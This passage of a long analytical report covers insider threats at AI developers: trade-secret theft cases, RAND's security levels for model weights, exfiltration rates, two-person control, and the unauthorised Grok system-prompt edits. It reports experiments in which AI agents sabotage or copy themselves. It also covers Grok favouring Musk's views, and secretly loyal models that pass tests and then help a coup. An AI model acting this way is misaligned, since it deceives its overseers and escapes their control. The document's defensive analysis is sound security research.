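Ding's sentence could be seen as lenient compared with the maximum of ten years on each theft count and with the sentences of other engineers. Chenguang Gong received 46 months for stealing technology that detects missile launches, in a case involving more than 3,600 files, the US Department of Justice announced. Anthony Levandowski received 18 months for stealing from Google's self-driving car project, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*, though President Trump pardoned him before he served any of it. Both men had pleaded guilty, which usually earns a shorter sentence, while Ding went to trial. However, a former Apple engineer received only six months in February 2024 for stealing car secrets, according to Engadget's *A former Google engineer was arrested for allegedly stealing AI secrets*.

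Chhabria thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low and sentenced Ding to almost twice its upper limit. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Ding was the main carer for his eight-year-old son, that his career was over and that the publicity had already deterred others. Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort" and said that its seriousness and the need for deterrence made a sentence without prison hard to accept.

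Federal sentencing guidelines for theft depend largely on the victim's loss, so a range this low suggests that the court could find little measurable loss to Google. Google still had its documents, and nobody had shown that a competitor used them. The value of a stolen design may become clear only years later, if at all.

A longer sentence might have done little to deter Ding. He had thought about the consequences, since he told a Zhisuan employee that he wouldn't dare return to the United States for some time. But nobody had stopped his uploads, and he had a ticket out of the country. If the tip had reached Google ten days later, he would probably have been in Beijing, where an American court could not have imprisoned him. Earlier detection would have made the threat of prison more credible than a higher maximum sentence could.

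The government has also acted against the people it believes backed him. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. It used a January 2023 law against foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The law does not require proof that a foreign government benefited. Americans may no longer invest in the five or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

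The State Department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed capital in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing and wants the sanctions lifted, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. However, the indictment describes a November 2023 agreement that gave an affiliate 7% of Zhisuan. China's commerce ministry also objected to the sanctions. Ding's lawyers say Zhisuan is defunct, so the sanctions matter mainly to MiraclePlus, which has other companies to finance. The sanctions might lead investors to question founders more closely when they offer to rebuild an employer's technology.

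### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with using or trying to use a device to intercept private conversations. He first appeared in court on 13 October. No court has decided whether the allegations are true, and he is presumed innocent.

OpenAI found the device on 30 September in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It was the size of a thumb, contained a microphone, and was hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Investigators believe it was installed about two days earlier, according to The News International's *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer accused of planting hidden recording device in office*. The room had no security camera, but footage from elsewhere in the office allegedly showed Alfozan near the room almost a dozen times in September, according to The Korea Times'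 *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). On 5 October, an unattended bag containing Alfozan's wallet, his identification and a similar device turned up in the building. OpenAI says it used its own AI models to trace the first device to him. It fired him and informed the FBI, which arrested him on 9 October.

The FBI also alleges that he spent about a month, until 16 September, asking an AI agent about meeting-room calendars and capabilities, according to The AZB's *FBI Arrests Former OpenAI Engineer Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device*. An engineer could have ordinary reasons to ask such questions, and these look suspicious mainly because of what OpenAI found two weeks later.

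OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. That statement does not address what the device recorded, and investigators could not at first read its encrypted storage. A recorded conversation among executives can reveal plans that are not in any file, and software that monitors uploads would not detect the recording.

Unlike Ding, who had permission to read what he copied, Alfozan had no authority to enter the conference room, according to the Justice Department's account in Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026). If the allegations are true, his job got him into the building, but a lock or a camera on the room might have stopped him. The Attorney General called the alleged theft a threat to national security, but the complaint does not explain what Alfozan wanted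 with the recordings. The charge is also simpler than economic espionage because it does not depend on whether a foreign government would have benefited.

### Signs of theft by someone with permission

A security team has to look at how much an employee copies, where the copies go, and whether the employee has another job or is about to leave, because opening a document with permission is almost no evidence of theft. Ding showed all of these warning signs, though not all at once.

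The destination of a file is harder to disguise than its contents. Removing a document's labels may hide its origin, but a rule that counts uploads to personal accounts would still have counted 129 on Ding's first day. However, honest employees also use personal accounts. Suppose 10 of a company's 100,000 employees are stealing documents, and an alarm for large uploads flags 8 of them and 1% of everyone else in a year. Investigators would then have to examine about 1,000 innocent people along with the 8 thieves.

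They could shorten the list by keeping only people who are also leaving the company. If half of the thieves and 2% of the innocent people on the list are leaving, 4 thieves and 20 innocent people remain, so 1 person in 6 is a thief. But honest people who are about to leave also save their payslips and family photographs, so more of them may be on the list. If 10% of the innocent people on the list are leaving, 100 of them remain and the proportion of thieves falls to 1 in 26. In both cases, the shorter list leaves out half of the thieves that the alarm caught.

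A check of Ding's last three months would have missed his main uploads, which had ended nearly eight months before he resigned, and found only the 66 files from December. Google needed logs going back 19 months to find his first upload, and it had them. Storing logs for longer costs much less than investigating more people.

Undisclosed outside work is often the most telling sign, but employers can rarely detect it from their own records. Google's contract forbade competing businesses, but a dishonest employee could ignore that, just as Ding lied to Fuller. However, MiraclePlus published a summary of the Beijing pitch the next day, including Ding's name and his claims about Google. An investigator who searched for him in Chinese on 8 December might have found it.

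Travel to China and Chinese nationality would also have pointed to Ding, but they would have pointed to many innocent colleagues too. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which the Biden administration ended in 2022, led to a series of prosecutions of American academics of Chinese origin, most of which failed. A badge scan in one country at the same time as a login from another is much better evidence, because few honest employees would have both on their records.

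Each of these signs is weak, and acting on one alone would be unfair to most of the people who show it. Searching existing logs does them little harm, so a company can reasonably do so whenever an alert leads to an interview, before accepting the employee's explanation. Because a thief may need only one copy of a model's weights, developers also try to prevent staff from taking those files at all.

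## Protecting model weights from staff: RAND's five security levels

Ding's documents described how to build a computer for training AI. To profit from them, he would still have needed chips, engineers, training data and a great deal of money. Someone who steals a finished model's weights needs only computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal. The thief avoids paying for training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. In 2024, running such a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words.

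A stolen copy of a model runs outside the developer's control, so the developer cannot see how the thief uses it, stop that use by closing an account, or recall the file. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) adds that a thief can retrain the copy to remove its safety measures. According to RAND, which cites leaks from Meta and the French company Mistral, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly by 2024.

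### Five kinds of attacker

The RAND team interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of leading AI companies and six national security officials. It sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, then asked what a company would need to defeat each class. This produced five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each including all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually defeat | Some of the measures it adds |
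|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Two-factor login, access logs, encrypted storage |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, searches for stray copies, outside testing |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees | Few copies, two-person control, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, weights encrypted in use |
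| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated networks, nobody alone with the system |

The team also listed 38 routes to the weights, ranging from unpatched software to a military takeover of the building. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real organisations. A $180 USB cable can give a stranger full control of a computer. At a London bank, thieves posing as overnight janitors installed devices that record keystrokes. The experts judged that states could use eight routes that the three weaker classes of attacker could not. A company cannot make up for neglecting one route by spending more on another, because attackers will use whichever route is unprotected.

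An outsider can get at model weights through staff by bribing or blackmailing an employee, or by training someone to apply for a job. RAND points out that recruiters need not reveal whom they work for, and can choose a story that suits the employee's beliefs. They might tell someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast that a leak would slow it down. They can also ask for a small favour, such as copying one file, and then threaten to report the employee unless they copy more.

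RAND's framework first covers insiders at SL3. RAND left them out of SL2, though it called them one of the biggest risks at that level, so a company could meet SL2 in full and have little protection against its own engineers. RAND put insiders in the same class as criminal syndicates because defending against either costs about the same. That makes sense for an employee with a grudge who acts alone. But an employee who works for a foreign intelligence service also has that service's tools and advice, and stopping that person may require SL4 or SL5 measures. In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was not yet achievable.

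SL3 also requires two independent layers of defence, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight. RAND counts a layer only if it should hold after all the others have failed completely, and testers must attack each one separately. Two filters that miss the same inputs would count as one layer at most.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

Extra copies of model weights protect against fires and disk failures, but each copy also gives a thief another target, and the model is only as secure as its least protected copy. At SL3, the company therefore keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, perhaps one each for training, research and serving customers, and researchers cannot make their own copies.

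Most staff need to use the weights but not to read them. The company can give them software that accepts text and returns the model's answer, like the software customers use, or more flexible tools that still never return the weights. Designing these tools is harder than it looks. For example, if a function returns a single weight, an engineer can copy the whole model by calling it once for every weight.

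RAND suggests limiting how many staff get freer access to the weights. Up to 100 people could run their own code on the weights, with a cap on how much data comes out. Up to 50 could work without a cap in a closed room with no outside computer connection, and only 20 could make full copies. The experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought no company could secure its weights without cutting the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable.

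### Two-person control

Under two-person control, a second person must approve any sensitive action. At SL3, at least two people must approve any change to code that protects the weights. Making a full copy of the weights requires several approvals, including one from a senior executive such as the head of information security.

Ordinary code review often has an exception for emergencies, which honest engineers seldom abuse. A malicious insider will look for it, so RAND says nobody should be able to bypass review, whether with an override or by editing the files directly. SL4 also requires a wait of at least 24 hours before a change takes effect. Otherwise, an attacker who controls two employees' laptops could propose a change from one and approve it from the other overnight.

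Two insiders can also work together. Suppose 20 people are allowed to approve copies, and one of them wants to steal the weights and has one accomplice among the other 19. If the thief can choose who approves the request, the rule won't stop them. If the system chooses at random, it has a 1 in 19 chance of picking the accomplice. The thief could still withdraw and resubmit the request until the system picked the accomplice, so the system should keep the same approver for a repeated request and report every refusal to the security team.

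### How long a covert copy would take

Model weights are very large files, which makes them easier to protect than Ding's 14,000 pages. RAND noted in 2024 that some leading models already took up a terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) or more. On an ordinary fast connection of one gigabit a second, a thief could copy a terabyte in

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000,000 bits per second = 8,000 seconds,

or about 2 hours and 13 minutes. If the computer that holds the weights can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour, one of the caps that RAND suggests, the same copy takes 2.5 million hours, or about 285 years.

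However, the thief may not need the whole file. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, but models still work fairly well with 4, which cuts the terabyte to 250 gigabytes. Many models also consist of partly separate "experts", only some of which are used for any given word. RAND warns that a quarter of such a model's weights might be enough to be dangerous, which would reduce the 250 gigabytes to 62.5. The table applies several of RAND's suggested caps to all three sizes.

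| Cap on outgoing data | Whole file (1,000 GB) | 4-bit copy (250 GB) | Quarter of the 4-bit copy (62.5 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 KB an hour | 285 years | 71 years | 18 years |
| 1 GB a month for one researcher | 83 years | 21 years | 5 years |
| 1 GB a month for each of 50 researchers | 20 months | 5 months | 38 days |
| 1% of the file a year, in total | 100 years | 25 years | 6 years |
| 5% of the file a year, in total | 20 years | 5 years | 15 months |

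The 50 personal allowances are the weak point. They add up to 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of the file, although RAND also suggests keeping the total below 1%. A company that gives out personal allowances therefore needs a separate limit on their sum, in case an attacker takes over many accounts. RAND advises planning as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than the file. That margin may be too small, because the two shortcuts in the table already make the amount an attacker must steal 16 times smaller.

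Delay is a defence because a thief who needs five years to copy the weights will end up with an outdated model, and the security team has five years to notice the traffic. An outdated model could still be dangerous if it can help someone make a weapon, so the most hazardous models need the tightest caps.

The experts argued heatedly over whether companies could operate under such limits. At SL4 the cap covers every connection to the protected computers, including those that serve customers. At 2,000 bytes per answer, 50 gigabytes a year allows 25 million answers, or about 68,000 a day, which is very few for a popular chatbot. The company could spread its customers over many separate installations, but it would then have more copies of the weights to guard, and an insider could take a small part of the weights from each.

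### Hardware that keeps the weights encrypted

A company can easily encrypt weights on a disk or while they travel between computers. But the chip must decrypt them to run the model, and an administrator who controls the machine may then be able to read them from its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by decrypting the weights and running the model only inside a sealed area of the chip. This area creates its own encryption key and never releases it. It runs only code that the company has checked and signed, and it outputs only the model's answer.

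RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing would be a major improvement. In mid-2024 the technology was not ready for everyday use, and the versions for AI chips did not protect against someone who tampered with the chip itself. Its security also depends on the people who check the code. An insider who gets a harmful program signed can make the sealed area release the weights, so the company still needs two-person control over signing.

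### Vetting and testing

At SL3 a company checks the background of every employee and rescreens those with access to the weights every six months. It also trains staff to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking information. In almost 40% of cases, people had noticed something worrying before the arrest. Colleagues can therefore give useful warnings, but the figure doesn't measure how often they notice the same behaviour in people who have done nothing wrong.

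RAND also recommends telling staff that the company monitors access to the weights and asking them to sign a statement about the consequences of a breach. Signing seems to make employees more careful, but it is unlikely to stop a determined thief, as Ding's affidavit showed.

To test its defences against insiders, a company can hire skilled outside attackers and give them an employee's login, the system's design and its code. It can also leave a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has reason to open, with an alarm that goes off if anyone does. Many experts thought such bait was ineffective. Most employees should not know where it is, because an insider who knows will avoid it. At SL4, the company also runs a program beside the real weights that constantly tries to send itself to the internet. If it ever succeeds, the security team learns of the hole before a thief uses it.

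### What the companies promise

In October 2024 Anthropic described plans for its ASL-3 security standard, which would apply to models that crossed certain thresholds of dangerous ability. The plans included many of the same measures, such as approval by several people, temporary access to weights, fake weights as bait, and research tools that never expose the real weights. At first the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) records that the company released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 protections that same month.

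Anthropic called the change a minor revision, but it meant the standard no longer covered the insiders most likely to succeed. The company explained in its February 2026 risk report, which Delaney and colleagues quote, that defending against such people "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

Anthropic also rewrote its whole policy that month. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest language about insiders is in the industry recommendations, which apply once AI can replace a company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. A developer should then be able to argue convincingly that even a malicious employee with the highest level of access could not use its models to cause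 a catastrophe. The controls would have to apply to everyone up to the chief executive, and security against theft would have to roughly match RAND's SL4.

Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard if other developers do not. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It plans to maintain or improve its own ASL-3 protections and, when its models reach the same threshold, to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. Ding's uploads showed that searching logs matters as much as keeping them.

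OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made more general statements, which Delaney and colleagues quote. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls for safeguards that are robust to malicious actors "either internal or external". The quoted passage from version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* concerns a different danger, that a model used inside the company might undermine human control. Neither passage excludes any type of insider, but neither specifies how skilled or well placed an insider the safeguards should stop. Anthropic promises less, since it explicitly excludes some insiders, but its statement is more informative.

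California and New York now require developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks from internal use of those models. The laws set no minimum standard for the plan. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to protect against insider threats, including sabotage or theft by the models themselves.

A newsletter article, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. That looks too high for Anthropic, because SL3 is the level meant to stop insiders and the company said in February that it could not yet stop sophisticated ones.

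### Misuse without theft

An employee can also misuse a model without copying it, by asking it for help with a cyberattack, for example. The limits on outgoing data that protect the weights don't prevent this, because twenty pages of attack instructions take up about 40 kilobytes, a tenth of what RAND's strictest cap would allow out in an hour.

Staff often have access to better models than the public does. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit unknown flaws in software, from 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. Delaney and colleagues note that employees may also use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters. Developers need these versions to measure what a model could do if misused, but they give an insider a stronger and less restricted tool than any a customer can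 buy.

Contractors add to the risk. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview in April through access Anthropic had given to a contractor, the same day the company launched the model's limited release.

Delaney and colleagues want companies to tell regulators how many employees and contractors have each kind of access to models, including unfiltered versions, and whether the company logs all their queries. They also want companies to measure how much more an internal model helps with weapons or hacking than public models do, because an insider gains little from a model that is no better than one anybody can use. They recommend giving regulators most of this information in confidence, since publishing details of the defences would help insiders get round them.

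Some of these insiders may be AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues note that many official programmes define an insider as a person, so they may not cover a model with the same access. They recommend testing each model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and limiting the damage it could do if both measures fail. The examples of sabotage and self-copying they cite come largely from experiments, and they accept that models may not behave this way in real use. But an agent with an engineer's permissions can do as much damage as an engineer, even by mistake, so these programmes should still cover it. Some defences will need to change, because the threat of dismissal doesn't deter a model, and a second approval isn't an independent check if it comes from another copy of the model that wrote the harmful change.

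### What the protection costs

Strict security slows research, including research on safety. Popular tools for finding faults in models and studying how they work inside need full access to the weights, so RAND concedes that using them would break the rules of SL3. The experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would most harm productivity, collaboration and company culture.

Protecting know-how is even more burdensome. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A researcher can give away such a method in a conversation or a conference talk, which a cap on outgoing data cannot prevent. The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people know all of it. At the highest security levels,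 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect companies to restrict researchers' travel and communication, which would make it harder for them to learn from one another.

These measures can also create distrust. SL4 includes monitoring systems that most employees cannot see, occasional tests of employees' honesty, and a ban on discussing weight security outside secure places. Suspicion may fall on employees who criticise the company, because a foreign recruiter would look for people with the same complaints. An employee who thinks the company hides too much could be a spy's target, but is much more likely to simply disagree with the company.

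On 9 October 2026, the day the FBI arrested Alfozan over the recording device, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

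The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the company objected to the manner of communication with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, even though talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can have good reason to talk to an evaluator and still disclose something the rules forbid. Whichever account is right, cautious colleagues will avoid all conversations with evaluators if they cannot tell which ones the rules allow, and evaluators will hear less about the models they are supposed to judge.

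This would weaken security too. Chief executives and senior engineers are insiders with more access than anyone, and their own staff are best placed to notice what they do. SL4 therefore includes instructions for reporting illegitimate access involving a senior official to someone outside the company, such as the FBI. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports that it has broken its scaling policy, promises to protect those who make them, and says it will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff raising safety concerns in public. These promises don't specify how much confidential detail an employee may give to an outside evaluator, and a company could prevent many disputes by writing that down in advance.

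## Unauthorised changes to a deployed chatbot: Grok's system prompt

An employee can change what a chatbot tells millions of people without modifying its weights. In February and May 2025, somebody edited the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network, X. A system prompt is the set of instructions that a developer gives a deployed model before any user's message. Grok's answers on political subjects changed immediately. xAI blamed the first edit on an employee and called the second "unauthorized".

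### How one line reaches every conversation

A language model bases its answer on all the text it receives. When a user asks a question, the provider's software puts the system prompt in front of it and sends both to the model. Every user gets the same prompt, so anyone who adds a line to it changes every conversation from then on. The change requires no retraining and can take effect within minutes.

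A few instructions in a system prompt can greatly change how a chatbot behaves. Simon Willison, an independent researcher who collects system prompts, describes how OpenAI used such instructions to create ChatGPT's study mode, in which the model acts as a tutor and won't do the user's homework. Instructions can also be very narrow. In April 2026, OpenAI's instructions for its coding agent Codex included one never to mention goblins, trolls or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant.

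Developers have slower and more controlled ways to change a model than editing its system prompt. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives the example of Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic found the parts of its model that represented the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified them until Claude brought up the bridge whatever the topic. Two computer scientists told the news site 404 Media that editing the prompt would suit someone who wanted a very fast change and didn't care what else it affected.

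Changes to a system prompt need the same controls as changes to code, even though a prompt is ordinary prose and a company may be tempted to treat it as wording rather than software. Each change should have a named author, a second person's approval, tests, a permanent record and a quick way to undo it. A model accepts any sentence, without the automatic checks that catch some faulty code, and nobody can reliably predict a line's effects by reading it. By May 2025 Claude's prompt had grown to 17,000 words, including many quick fixes for problems found after release, so a reviewer could easily overlook one more.

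### Two changes that xAI disowned

In February, within days of the launch of Grok 3, a new line in the system prompt told Grok to ignore all sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Users found the line because xAI let people read the prompt, and xAI removed it when they complained. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an unnamed employee who used to work at OpenAI and had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Babuschkin said Musk was not involved and added that "the system is working as it should".

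This was true only in that outsiders found the line and xAI removed it. The company had also let one employee change a public chatbot's system prompt alone. Babuschkin said the employee thought the change would help, which would make it a misjudgement rather than an attack, but a malicious employee could have made the same change just as easily.

Removing the line didn't fully restore the old answers. In tests that April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that xAI may have steered Grok in other ways, such as further training.

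The second change was much more conspicuous. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone altered the prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. Grok began to answer unrelated questions with long passages about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory. It did this when users asked about a baseball player's salary, a wrestling match and a picture of a dog. When users objected, Grok often replied with an apology and then returned to the subject.

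Aric Toler, a *New York Times* reporter, first documented the replies, and journalists at CNBC and Gizmodo confirmed the pattern. The replies stopped within hours, and many were deleted. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Late on 15 May, it said in a statement that the change had directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic" and had broken company policy. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI's admission that someone had circumvented its "existing code review process for prompt changes".

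xAI did not say who made the change or how they got round the review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that it also didn't say what had happened to those involved. Musk had often promoted claims about violence against white South Africans, so many people suspected him, but no public evidence shows who was responsible. The social scientist Zeynep Tufekci got Grok to produce what it presented as the altered instructions. These fit the replies, but a chatbot can invent such a text.

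On 15 May Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggested this might be a side effect of the altered prompt, which reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of mainstream accounts in general. If so, part of the change remained in effect after the "white genocide" replies had stopped.

xAI promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on "every prompt change", according to IT-Online. It would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review. It would also set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

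### The antisemitic replies of July

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic replies on X. This time xAI blamed a faulty update and did not allege that anyone had acted without permission.

xAI had just been trying to change Grok's political tone. Over the 4 July weekend, it added a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). A separate update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and stayed in place for 16 hours (Maginative, 2025). According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said this update contained outdated code that made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones.

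xAI investigated by running experiments with parts of the instructions removed. It identified three lines as the cause. They told Grok to speak bluntly without fear of offending people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In a thread full of hatred, following the tone meant adding more. Most of this advice would look harmless to a reviewer.

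Ian Bicking, a programmer whom Willison quotes, thought it credulous to blame the prompt alone, because other companies' models would not turn to Nazism after a small change in instructions. Musk also said the underlying model was taking in too much "garbage". The prompt and the model could both be at fault, since a careless prompt can more easily push a poorly trained model into extremism.

### What xAI's remedies would catch

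Publishing prompts would expose a line as blatant as the one in February, provided the published text matches what the model receives. In July the two did not match, and Willison found in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people had never appeared in the published versions. xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison recommended that its software publish each prompt automatically when it went live.

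Automatic publication could still miss text that reaches the model by another route. For example, Grok reads posts from X, and OpenAI's GPT-5 appeared to receive a hidden prompt in addition to the one its business customers wrote. Outsiders can partly check a published prompt by asking the model to repeat its instructions in several separate conversations. If the answers match word for word, they are probably genuine, because invented ones would tend to differ. However, a developer can train or instruct the model to refuse such requests.

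xAI seems to have stopped publishing its prompts. The GitHub page of the company, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, showed in late September 2026 that it had last updated Grok's prompts on 18 November 2025, although it had updated other projects that month. A new version, Grok 4.20, had begun to reach users by March, as Miller (2026), in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, reports. xAI could have left the published instructions unchanged for ten months, but that is unlikely. In April 2026 Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI company that published the system prompts of its chat products. The old files may now mislead people who assume they are current.

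Mandatory review would have stopped both employees if software had enforced it. xAI already had a review process in May, but it lacked software to block unapproved text, like the launch system that protects a training run. Companies often edit prompts in a hurry to stop bad answers, and someone working at 3:15 in the morning has a plausible reason not to wait for a colleague. Companies could address this by keeping a second person on call at all hours to review changes.

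Outsiders cannot see whether xAI enforces its review, and they might not be told if it stopped. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found that another xAI product, a machine-written encyclopedia, had stopped reviewing edits without announcing it.

As for the monitoring team, its chance of noticing a bad change depends on how many answers the change affects. Suppose the team reads 100 randomly chosen answers an hour. If a new line spoils 1 answer in 10, the chance that the sample includes at least one spoiled answer is

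1 − 0.9^100,

or more than 99.99%. If it spoils only 1 in 10,000, because few people ask about the subject, the chance is about 1%. The team would need nearly 30,000 answers for a 95% chance. The May change was closer to the first case and the February change to the second. Even a person who read one of the February answers might notice nothing wrong, because an answer that leaves out some sources can look complete.

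The team could catch narrow changes by regularly asking Grok a fixed set of sensitive questions and comparing its answers with those it gave under the last approved prompt. Some of the questions should be kept secret from the people who edit the prompt, since an insider who knew them all could write an instruction that exempted those questions.

In July, xAI's monitoring either missed the replies or failed to stop them quickly. xAI thanked "the millions of users on X" for helping it identify the problem, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). Users had also found the February and May changes. The company has released little information that would show whether the monitoring team still exists.

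Some controls work whether a bad line comes from a rogue employee or an honest one.

| Control | Change by a rogue employee | Mistake in an approved update |
|---|---|---|
| Software that refuses unapproved text | Stops anyone acting alone | Doesn't help |
| Automatic publication | Outsiders can spot the line | Outsiders can spot it if they foresee its effect |
| Test questions before release | Help if the employee cannot skip or predict them | Catch the kinds of harm that testers thought of |
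| Release to a few users first | Limits the harm if the employee cannot skip it | Limits the harm |
| Quick return to the last good version | Shortens the episode | Shortens the episode |

If xAI had first sent the July update to 1% of conversations, 16 hours of bad replies would have reached about as many people as 10 minutes of them at full scale. But with fewer users to complain, xAI might have taken longer to notice. It would also have needed to run the tests with hostile threads, not just single questions, because the faulty lines caused most of the harm when Grok was replying to other people's posts.

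### When the insider outranks the reviewers

All these controls depend on somebody being able to refuse the change. While dealing with the July episode, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt. He ran the company, so he needed nobody's permission. Two-person control is of little use in such a case, because an employee who objects to the edits has to reject the work of a boss who can fire them.

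Musk has been open about wanting Grok to be less "politically correct", and users who dislike this can choose another chatbot, but concealed influence is harder to resist. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) calls a model secretly loyal if it advances the interests of a particular person or organisation, its principal, without the knowledge of its operators, auditors or users. The principal could be a foreign state or an executive of the company that built the model.

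Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* sorts loyalties from narrow to broad by when they take effect (from a single trigger to any situation the model assesses as suitable) and by what the model then does (from one fixed action to any action it selects to serve the loyalty). The May prompt made Grok bring up one fixed subject in almost any conversation, which is why people noticed it. A capable model that waited for a good opportunity and chose its own methods would be much harder to detect.

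Kwon and colleagues point out that a widely used model has already consulted one person's views before answering some political questions. This matches Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. When a user asked which side it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, Grok searched X for Elon Musk's posts. The Decoder found that it also did this for questions about abortion and immigration, but not for one about mangoes, and that Grok's official prompt contained no instruction to do so. xAI said the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and so looked up what the company or Musk thought. The company then instructed the model to form its own view.

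If this explanation is right, nobody planted the behaviour, so it would not meet Forethought's definition, which requires someone to have caused the loyalty on purpose. The searches were also visible to users. But the case shows that a model can favour its owner even when its published instructions don't mention him.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider the most extreme consequences in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Davidson also discussed in a podcast with Filan (2025), *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. They argue that past coups needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers had to follow orders and officials had to keep working, and any of them could refuse or warn others. If AI systems did this work, a leader might no longer need so many people's consent.

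They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey only that person. A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack or design weapons. Or the leaders of an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty. Those models could pass the loyalty on to later models they helped develop, until customers, including armed forces, were relying on models that had it. The models would pass the usual tests and do their jobs until they had a chance to act on the loyalty.

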